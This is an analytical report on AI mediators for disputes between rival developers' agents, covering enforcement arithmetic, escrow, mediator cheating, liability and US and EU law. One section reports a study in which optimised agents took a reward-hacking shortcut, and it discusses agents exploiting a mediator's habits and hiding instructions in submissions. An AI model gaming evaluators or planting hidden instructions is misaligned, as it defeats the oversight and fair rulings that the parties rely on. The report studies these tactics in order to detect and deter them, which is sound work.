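In the earlier example, the mediator saved each side 14 dollars a case. If *d* is 0.999, a side without a deposit will accept losses of up to 999 × 14 dollars, or about 14,000 dollars.

The condition, without the deposit, comes from a model of medieval trade in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990). Merchants in the model never meet the same partner twice, and no state enforces judgments. A judge hears complaints and keeps a list of unpaid judgments. A merchant can complain only if it checked its partner's record before the deal, so everyone checks, and nobody trades honestly with a merchant on the list. Merchants behave honestly and pay judgments as long as *d* is at least 0.9, even if cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a record check costs a third of an honest profit, a complaint costs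 three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way.

The history behind the model is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues had the Champagne fairs in mind, but Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs, though. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion for contracts in general, that parties are limited in the payments they can promise if only they enforce the contract.

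The limit depends mostly on how often the two sides meet. Suppose a side discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, to allow for interest and for the chance that the relationship ends.

| Mediated cases a year | *d* | Largest loss a side will pay without a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 130 dollars |
| 12 | 0.992 | about 1,700 dollars |
| 100 | 0.999 | about 14,000 dollars |
| 2,000 | 0.99995 | about 280,000 dollars |

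Tilt lowers the limit for the side it hurts. With a tilt of 2.3 points on 200-dollar cases, that side saves 9.40 dollars a case, and its limit at 100 cases a year drops to about 9,400 dollars. A tilt of 7 points just meets the acceptance condition, but the side then saves nothing and has no reason to pay any ruling. The limit also applies to the total a side owes at one time. A side that has lost ten 2,000-dollar cases and paid none of them saves 20,000 dollars by refusing all ten.

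The condition is too strict if the winner can take an unpaid ruling to human arbitration. If the winner would succeed there nine times in ten, refusing to pay saves the loser only a tenth of the sum on average, so the limit is roughly ten times higher.

### Last cases and large cases

When a contract has a known end date, neither side has a reason to pay what the last ruling orders, because no later case is at stake. Both sides can see this in advance, so neither has a reason to pay the second-last ruling either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first case. In practice companies have other business to protect, but two developers should still avoid a fixed end date. They have less to gain from walking out if the contract renews automatically, requires a notice period, and has the mediator decide every case that arose before the notice.

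Mediation fails in rare, large disputes for a simpler reason. The loser may owe more than future mediation is worth to it. Two companies with 100 small cases a year and one million-dollar security breach will settle the small cases through the mediator and fight over the breach. According to Milgrom and colleagues, judges at the fairs had to keep an award below what attending future fairs was worth to the loser. Two developers could cap the mediator's awards in the same way, but the victim of the breach would then recover only part of its loss. They would do better to send any case above the limit to a tribunal whose awards a court will enforce.

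Companies that rarely deal with each other can raise the limit by sharing a mediator with many others. If every company in a pool checks for unpaid rulings before it deals, a company that refuses to pay loses the savings from dealing with all of them. The weakness is that a company could return under a new name. Milgrom and colleagues also concede that their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat travelled from one trading centre to another, and rival registers of AI disputes would also need a way to share such news.

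### Whether agents follow the arithmetic

The condition assumes that a party compares sums of money. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models do this in a game where an agent could pay to find out about a danger to another agent. He varied the agent's share of the benefit, so that paying was sometimes profitable for it and sometimes not. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when paying was slightly unprofitable and always paid when it was slightly profitable. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

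None of these models was given a ruling it could refuse. If they behaved the same way with a ruling, an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol would stop paying as soon as refusal became profitable, while one on Fable 5 might keep paying a crooked mediator. The principals should therefore decide whether to pay. Similarly, in Stone's draft protocol, an agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute, and must do so within 72 hours for smaller transactions.

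### Deposits, escrow and automatic execution

A deposit raises the limit by its full amount if it pays interest to the company that posted it. Without interest, the threat of forfeiting it is weaker. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the right to collect 5,000 dollars in ten years is worth about 1,900 dollars today, so a company that refuses a ruling now loses only that much. The threat grows as the end date approaches and the value of future cases disappears. A neutral party should hold the deposit until the last open case closes.

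Deposits don't solve the problem of the million-dollar breach. At 100 cases a year, each side would have to post about 986,000 dollars. If that money would earn 4 per cent in the account but 10 per cent in the business, the deposit would cost each side about 59,000 dollars a year, while the arrangement saves each side 1,400.

With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the time for complaints has passed or the mediator has ruled. The loser can't refuse to pay, because it never has the money. In Stone's draft, the payment service releases, refunds or splits the sum according to the ruling, and anyone with the case file can recompute the result. His example is an agent that books a 250-dollar hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but hadn't named the state. The customer gets 175 dollars back and the seller keeps 75.

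Escrow delays every payment. If a seller waits 72 hours for 200 dollars at 10 per cent annual interest, the delay costs about 16 cents. If one payment in 100 leads to a dispute, the delays cost about 16 dollars per dispute, more than half of the 28 dollars that the mediator saves the two sides together. Escrow therefore suits markets with many disputes or little trust. It also covers only the price, and an agent that deletes a client's database during a 200-dollar job can cause far more damage than that.

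With automatic execution, it matters what happens if the mediator fails to rule. An automatic refund would let a buyer win by knocking the mediator offline. Stone recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators, although a table in the same draft lists a refund as the default.

In Ng and Shen's market simulation, honest agents earned the most when a mediator could carry out their trades. This supports having a mediator carry out agreements rather than punishing agents who break them. When agents instead signed contracts with a penalty for breach, they broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due. Honest agents earned 852 units in total when victims could pay to file a complaint with a judge, and 685 when agents could pay to punish cheats. Both totals were lower than when agents could only talk, because few agents wanted to pay for enforcement.

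### Agents that learn to please the mediator

A side can comply with every ruling and still undermine the agreement by training its agents to exploit the mediator's habits. This does more than rehearsing a single case against a copy of the mediator, because the agents carry what they have learnt into every later case. It may not be deliberate, since a developer that rewards its agents for winning reinforces whatever tactics win.

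Malenfant's study contains a clear example, although it has no mediator. He used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on Muse Spark 1.1. The agents' success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share that paid for the information they were supposed to need fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. They had found a shortcut, because the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one in the training cases. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

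In a dispute system, the equivalent sign is a win rate that rises without better cases. If A's agents go from winning 50 per cent of their cases to 58, the two sides can give the same files to a reference model that A's developer hasn't trained against. If A's win rate also rises with the reference model, A may be keeping better records or settling its weak claims early. If it stays at 50, the agents have probably adapted to the mediator. If the mediator and the reference model disagree as often as the two Claude versions did, detecting a 5-point change in the gap between A's two win rates takes about 690 cases in each period, so this check suits only pairs of companies with many disputes.

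Testing with matched cases takes less data. The auditor takes an old case, reverses the decisive fact, such as whether the customer confirmed the price, and has A's agent argue both versions. An agent that wins on the evidence should win one and lose the other. If it often wins both, the mediator is responding more to its writing than to the facts. Malenfant repaired his agents in a similar way, by training them on pairs of cases that differed only in the hidden danger. The five models he tried this on then relied on the information they had paid for, whichever pattern the cases followed.

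The two sides have several ways to limit adaptation:

- **Standard evidence forms.** Each side fills in dates, amounts and references to logs, with a short space for argument. Stone would have buyers attach machine-readable tests to an order, such as a required format, so that software can settle some disputes without a mediator. His hotel customer attached none, and he warns that about 40 per cent of cases on Kleros, the crowd-juror platform, turn on an ambiguous specification.
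- **Changing the model drawn.** A trick that depends on one model's quirks should fail before another, as Malenfant's shortcut did when the pattern changed. Preferences that all the models share will survive the change.
- **Penalties.** These should apply to specific acts, such as hidden instructions in a submission or invented evidence. They shouldn't apply to a rising win rate, which may be honest.

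A penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating even when most attempts go unnoticed. A hidden instruction that raises the chance of winning a 2,000-dollar case by 8 percentage points is worth 160 dollars. If the mediator's operator catches one attempt in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1,600 dollars. The cheating party will pay only if the penalty falls within the limit that applies to its other losses, so the deposit should cover the penalty.

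### Whether the mediator could cheat unnoticed

Economists have a precise test for auctioneers that can be applied to the mediator's owner. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. A departure from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, if the highest bidder offers 100 dollars and should pay the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can charge 99 even when that bid was lower, because the winner can't tell whether someone else really bid 99. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure from them.

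A mediator that recommends prices can cheat in the same way. Suppose a seller would accept 800 dollars, a buyer would pay 1,200, and the agreed rule is to meet halfway, at 1,000. If the buyer's developer runs the mediator, the mediator can announce 850 instead. The seller loses 150 dollars but sees no sign of cheating, because 850 would be the right price if the buyer's limit were 900. The buyer sees none either, because 850 would also be right if the seller's limit were 500. Only comparing the two limits would expose the cheat, so each side can seal its limit with a cryptographic hash before the mediator names a price, and an auditor can later open a random sample.

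This weakness is hard to eliminate through design. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) proves that, in one class of markets, a mediator that makes honesty every party's best strategy and also meets one other design requirement will sometimes have a profitable way to cheat that nobody can detect.

Showing both sides the same messages prevents some cheating. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an auctioneer who invents a bid for one buyer based on what the other has offered. The auctioneer can do this when passing messages on privately, but not when every buyer receives every message. In a dispute, both sides should likewise receive the full file, the ruling and the reasons at the same time.

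A biased ruling can go unnoticed, because in any close case a neutral mediator might have ruled the same way. The sides can detect the bias only through statistics on many rulings, or by rerunning the case on the agreed model.

| Arrangement | How the owner or host could cheat | Whether a side could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Closed outside model on its developer's servers | Change the instructions or the version | Only from hundreds of cases, unless the developer offers attestation |
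| Open-weight model on a neutral host | Load another file or edit the instructions | Yes, if a side or the auditor reruns the case |
| Rotation of the two developers' closed models | Tilt the model on its own turns | Only from hundreds of cases, and both developers have a motive |
| Panel with published votes | Tilt one member | Partly, from how often that member dissents |
| One audited closed model with attestation | Tamper with the secure hardware | Usually, but not if someone has stolen the chip's signing key |

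An open-weight model on a neutral host does best on this test, and rotation does worst. But the test only covers departures from the agreed rule, so it can't detect a preference that a developer trained into the model before the audit.

The owner's incentive to cheat matters as well as its opportunity. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report an honest merchant as a cheat unless the merchant pays a bribe. A merchant who pays once can expect more demands, so it refuses and takes its business away, and the judge loses the fees. Fees are a weaker safeguard for a mediator. If the host earns 2 dollars a case and *d* is 0.999, its future fees from one pair of companies are worth about 2,000 dollars, and one side could gain that much from a single rigged case. A host with many clients has more to lose, but a host with few should also post a deposit. Milgrom and colleagues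 think the hardest bribe to prevent is one from a merchant who wants the judge to conceal an unpaid judgment. If the host signs every ruling and sends it to both sides, the winner can prove the debt without the host's help.

### Secrets

Comparing files exposes cheating, but it also exposes secrets. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, all at Google, 2025) proposes something close to the warhead inspectors' information barrier, with a language model inside the sealed box. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, and the allowed inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, two people who want to know which of them is richer each enter their wealth, and the model may answer only "first" or "second".

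The proposal depends on three conditions. The model must keep nothing after it answers, so that it can't learn from one case or use it against a side in the next. The system must enforce the agreed limits on inputs and outputs and prove that it has done so. The model must also be good enough for the task and free of hidden aims. Shumailov and colleagues say that engineers can only partly meet these conditions today.

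Cryptographic methods can already compare two prices without revealing them, and Shumailov and colleagues accept that their own method may be worse for small, well-defined calculations. A model is useful when the secret is a large set of contracts and logs, which no practical cryptographic method can interpret. The guarantee is then weaker, because it depends on the model's behavior, not a mathematical proof.

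Even if the mediator says only whether the two sides' price limits overlap, A could run it repeatedly with different invented limits and find B's limit among 1,024 possible values in ten runs. The mediator should therefore run only once per deal. Under the halfway rule, even one run reveals too much, because a seller can work out the buyer's limit from its own limit and the price. A mediator that names a price without a fixed formula reveals less, but then neither side can check its arithmetic.

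Rulings, by contrast, need reasons, so that the losing side can decide whether to appeal. The sides could let the mediator choose each reason from a fixed list, with entries such as "the payment log contradicts the claim". With 32 reasons on the list, each choice reveals at most five bits of information (as much as five yes-or-no answers) beyond the ruling itself.

Someone also has to host the sealed environment, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral party running secure hardware. They note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to keep data in their own memory confidential or to guarantee that nothing remained after a case, so the host would have to isolate the machine and switch it off between cases. Fully proving what is running also requires an open model and open software, but each side could then use its own copy of the model to prepare attacks. *Trusted Model Environment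 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a newer design that adds protection for sensitive inputs and lets several parties verify the computation. The paper claims the design meets all six requirements it sets, but that claim needs an independent test.

If the mediator is a closed model on its developer's servers, the sides can partly check whether the developer keeps a promise not to train on their files. They can plant invented details in a few test cases and later prompt the developer's new models for them. If a model reproduces the details, that would prove a breach. It would be much harder to show that the developer had read the files to learn how its rivals bargain.

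### When rivals will pool what they know

Two developers may want the mediator to share some of what it learns, such as which frauds fool their agents. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) shows when competing firms gain from such sharing.

In the paper's example, two shops sell the same two products, and each knows one of two facts about every customer. A shop makes a sale if it offers the product the customer wants, and the shops split the sale if both do. The paper gives general formulas, which can be illustrated with 100 customers. Suppose both shops already serve 60 correctly, only shop A serves 13, only shop B serves 22, and both get 5 wrong. A then makes 43 sales (half of 60, plus 13) and B makes 52. The last two columns add a giant competitor that always offers the right product.

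| What the mediator passes on | A | B | A, with the giant | B, with the giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 52 | 26.5 | 31 |
| Only facts about the 5 customers both get wrong | 45.5 | 54.5 | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| Everything | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Without the giant, B refuses to share everything because it would lose half of the 22 customers that only it serves correctly. Both shops gain if the mediator passes on only what neither could work out alone. With the giant in the market, both shops gain from full sharing. B already loses half of those 22 customers, so it gives up less by letting A compete for them, and it gains a share of A's 13.

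Developers could follow the same pattern. If a new fraud fools both sides' agents, the mediator can warn both. If only B's agents recognise it, B has no reason to teach A's agents unless A has something similar to offer or a stronger competitor threatens them both. Even then, if B knew far more than A, it would accept only a scheme in which A shared everything and B shared part. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also find that a stronger competitor can make sharing less attractive when the firms' combined data still doesn't identify what each customer wants.

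The data-pooling model assumes an honest mediator and leaves competition law aside, and two large developers could not safely do either. The giant in that model learns nothing from the pool because it already knows everything about the customers, but a real giant would learn from it. If the strongest competitor also developed the outside mediator, the two sides should run that mediator on a neutral host or keep their pooled data away from it.

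## Who answers for the mediator's rulings

Suppose the mediator overlooks an e-mail in which a hotel agreed to a refund, and a travel agency's customer loses 2,000 dollars. Nobody cheated, so penalties and deposits don't help, and the customer wants to know who will put it right. Five parties had some part in the mistake:

- The developer trained the model that missed the e-mail.
- The operator ran the model, and may have cut the file short or used the wrong instructions.
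- The body that runs the procedure assigned the mediator and sent out the ruling.
- The auditor passed the model.
- The principals, or the companies acting for them, agreed to the mediator knowing that it would sometimes be wrong.

None of them could afford to guarantee every ruling. If 5 per cent of rulings on 2,000-dollar cases are wrong, compensating the losers would cost an average of 100 dollars a case, but the mediator in the earlier examples earns only 2 dollars. Human arbitration offers no such guarantee either. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which cover cases where a model drafts the decision, the parties agree that neither the association nor the human arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case.

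An honest mistake in a ruling therefore calls for an appeal, and liability should cover broken promises. Each party can make promises about what it controls. The developer can promise to keep the model version unchanged and to disclose its ties to either side. The operator can promise to run the agreed model on complete files. The procedure body can promise to check for conflicts of interest and keep records, and the auditor can promise to carry out the tests it reports. The principals are responsible for payment. If the travel agency chose the mediator on its customer's behalf, it should answer to the customer for that choice.

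Promises also spare the losing party from having to prove why the model ruled as it did. JAMS points out that lawsuits assume a reasonably identifiable chain of causation, which is hard to establish when the cause is a series of technical decisions. But comparing file fingerprints is enough to show that the host ran the wrong file.

### Responsibility under each option

| Option | Who can answer | Where responsibility thins out |
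|---|---|---|
| Closed outside model | Its developer, which controls the weights and the servers | The developer owes the sides only what it has signed |
| Open-weight model | The host, and whoever wrote the instructions | Usually no maker stands behind the use |
| Rotation | The developer whose model had the turn | The complaint goes to the opponent, which may have complaints of its own |
| Panel | The body that chose the members and the voting rule | No single member decided |
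| Jointly audited model | The developer for its records, the auditor for its tests, the host for the copy it runs | Nobody answers for a preference that a competent audit missed |

Companies often publish open weights under standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which supply the work "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. That leaves the host to answer for the mediator's rulings, but a host earning 2 dollars a case may have little money to pay a claim. This is another reason for the host to post a deposit or carry insurance.

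A panel's worst mistakes, the unanimous ones, are the hardest to blame on any one developer. If three models split two to one, changing either majority vote would have reversed the ruling. If all three are wrong, changing any one vote would not have reversed it, so each developer can truthfully say that its model made no difference. Models from different companies share many errors, so unanimous mistakes will be fairly common. The body that assembled the panel should therefore answer for the panel as a whole and replace models whose votes are repeatedly found wrong on appeal.

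### What to record

For each ruling, the procedure body should keep:

- the model and version, with fingerprints of the weights, instructions and settings;
- the file exactly as the mediator read it, including the order of the submissions;
- anything the mediator consulted outside the file;
- each panel member's vote;
- the reasons;
- the declarations of ties in force that day, and the numbers behind any random draw.

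The version matters because rulings can change between versions, as they did on Lemon's disputes. The Wolters Kluwer article on those disputes compares choosing a model to choosing a human tribunal, which parties put much of their effort into because different arbitrators can decide the same facts differently. A record that names only the developer doesn't show which version ruled, just as an award that named only the arbitrator's law firm wouldn't show who decided the case.

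The losing party can check the written reasons against the file. If the mediator wrote that the hotel never agreed to a refund, but the file contains an e-mail in which it did, the customer has grounds for an appeal. If a person reviews the model's draft, the record should also include the draft and the person's changes.

### Grounds for challenge

A losing party may also want to challenge the arrangement itself, without disputing the merits of the case. The remedy should depend on what went wrong.

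A changed model is the easiest fault to prove, because its fingerprint won't match the agreed model's. The procedure body can rerun the case on the agreed model for about a dollar a side, and the new ruling replaces the old one.

An undisclosed tie between the mediator and one side, such as that side owning shares in the mediator's developer, should cancel the ruling and send the case to another mediator. The loser shouldn't have to prove that the tie affected the result, since that would take hundreds of cases. But the sides should agree on how large a tie must be to count, or losers will look for trivial ones.

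A **failed test** affects many rulings at once. Suppose a new audit finds that the mediator ruled against B 5 percentage points too often over the past 300 cases, each worth 200 dollars. About 15 rulings wrongly went against B, but nobody can tell which. Rerunning all 300 cases on another model could change more rulings than that for unrelated reasons. If the two models disagreed on 11 per cent of cases, as the two Claude versions did, 33 rulings would change. It is simpler for A to pay B the expected loss of 0.05 × 200 × 300 = 3,000 dollars.

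### What an appeal should cost

If appeals go to human arbitration, almost every loser of a large case would contest the ruling, as the earlier examples showed. The table shows how likely a reversal must be for an appeal to be worth its cost, at three different costs. The first is the hypothetical 15 dollars for human arbitration used in the earlier examples. The second is Kleros's minimum of about 60 dollars a case, according to Arbitova's *The arbiter*. The third is the 2,500 dollars that the American Arbitration Association charges to file a claim in its AI-led procedure.

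| Stake | 15-dollar appeal | 60-dollar appeal | 2,500-dollar appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 7.5% | 30% | never worthwhile |
| 2,000 dollars | 0.75% | 3% | never worthwhile |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.15% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 1 million dollars | 0.0015% | 0.006% | 0.25% |

If appeals are too cheap for the stake, the sides can charge a penalty *F* for losing one. With an appeal cost *c* and a stake *S*, a loser then appeals only if its chance of reversal exceeds

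(*c* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*).

In a 2,000-dollar case where an appeal costs 15 dollars, a 90-dollar penalty for losing raises the chance of success needed to make an appeal worthwhile from 0.75 to about 5 per cent. That would deter most hopeless appeals without putting off the customer with the overlooked e-mail. In a 200-dollar case the same penalty would raise the threshold to 36 per cent, so the penalty should grow with the stake.

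If appeals cost too much for the amount at stake, a second model from an unrelated family can review them first, and a person needs to decide only the cases where the two models disagree.

### Whether a US court will enforce a model's ruling

If the loser won't pay, the winner may need a court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court must confirm an arbitration award unless the act gives it a reason not to, as the Supreme Court noted in *Hall Street v. Mattel*, a 2008 decision available on FindLaw. Section 10 of the act, headed *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* in the U.S. Code (2024), gives four grounds for cancelling an award:

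- someone obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- the arbitrators were evidently partial or corrupt;
- they committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence;
- they exceeded their powers.

An undisclosed tie could count as partiality, but overlooking an e-mail fits none of these grounds. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street* that parties can't add grounds by contract, so developers who want a remedy for wrong rulings have to build an appeal into their procedure.

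It is doubtful that the act covers a ruling by a model alone. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that enforceability is questionable if no human signs off on the award. But she also noted that the act basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which could include letting a model decide.

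In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, because the petition raised no issue of federal law and less than $75,000 was at stake. Most disputes between agents involve much less money than that, so any litigation over them will usually end up in state courts.

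A California law in force from 1 January 2027 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information outside the record without telling the parties beforehand, according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the law does not settle where assistance ends and delegation begins. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to a procedure with no human arbitrator, since nobody would be delegating anything.

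The law may be challenged. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal act. But in Quebec, a court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026).

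Developers can get around this doubt in two ways. A human arbitrator can review and sign each ruling above a certain size. For smaller cases, the developers can sign a contract in which each promises to pay what the mediator decides. If one doesn't pay, the other could sue for breach of contract without calling the ruling an award, though it would lose the fast confirmation that the federal act offers.

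### The European Union's rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act counts AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which covers arbitration and mediation. The act's preamble limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A mediator that issues binding rulings would very probably count as high-risk, while one that only recommends moves to agents might not.

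The duties attached to these uses don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as dispute resolution and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

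The act partly fills the gap that open weights leave. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and human oversight. For an open-weight mediator, the company with these duties would probably be the host or the procedure body. Regulators enforce the duties, so they wouldn't get the hotel customer's money back. The act also requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short if the sides repeat their audit once a year and a failed test can reopen a year's rulings.

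### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and now takes commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties have to opt in. The law firm Travers Smith reports in *AI arbitrators* that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

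The parties file their arguments and evidence, then check and comment on the model's summaries. The model drafts an award, and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it before signing. The association explains in *The AAA AI Arbitrator* that it keeps a person in charge because AI doesn't bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability as a human does. But the rules shield the arbitrator from liability, so in practice the arbitrator answers for the award by correcting it before signing. Afterwards, a party has ten business days to request corrections of clerical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision itself.

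The disclosure rules leave a gap when the parties are rival developers, because the human arbitrator must disclose any financial interest or past relationship with a party, but nothing similar is required about the company whose model drafts the award. The AI arbitrator also picks the person who reviews its work, although a party can object. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

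It is hard to judge how well a human reviewer has checked the mediator's draft ruling. Travers Smith warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output, and would like the parties to know whether the reviewer confirmed or overturned the draft. Two developers could ask how often reviewers overturn drafts across all cases. They could also give reviewers a few drafts with planted mistakes and count how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

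The published evidence is limited. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to early testing, and the association now calls them early results. But as of March 2026 the system had not issued its first award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of about 44 per cent at the midpoints and roughly twice the advertised time saving.

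In the presentation *Practical Exposure to AI*, Didia (2026), the association's technology chief, says the association tested the system on completed cases and aims for it to match human arbitrators. The presentation gives no accuracy figures, so developers considering the service should ask for them.

### A start-up with one named arbiter

Arbitova works in almost the opposite way. According to its own terms, it holds a buyer's payment in escrow on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and divides it if the two sides disagree. Arbitova's team runs the only arbiter. Claude reads the delivery and the complaint and proposes a split with a confidence score. A person reviews the case only if the score is below 0.85, so a mistake with a score of 0.85 or more would go through unreviewed. If one side's agent also ran on Claude, the proposal would come from that side's own model family.

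Arbitova promises to publish the reasoning, votes and confidence for every ruling, which is far more than the American Arbitration Association shows the parties, but its appeal process is weaker. The ledger entry is final, and a loser can only post a complaint on GitHub. The team may then choose to compensate the loser from the fees it has collected. Arbitova charges 2 per cent for a ruling, so fully compensating one loser would use up the fees from 50 cases of the same size.

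The service runs only on a test network, and Arbitova concedes that its system hasn't yet handled real disputes. Two developers could still copy its practice of recording the reasoning and votes, but share those records only with each other. They could also have a human arbitrator sign the larger rulings so that a court is more likely to enforce them.
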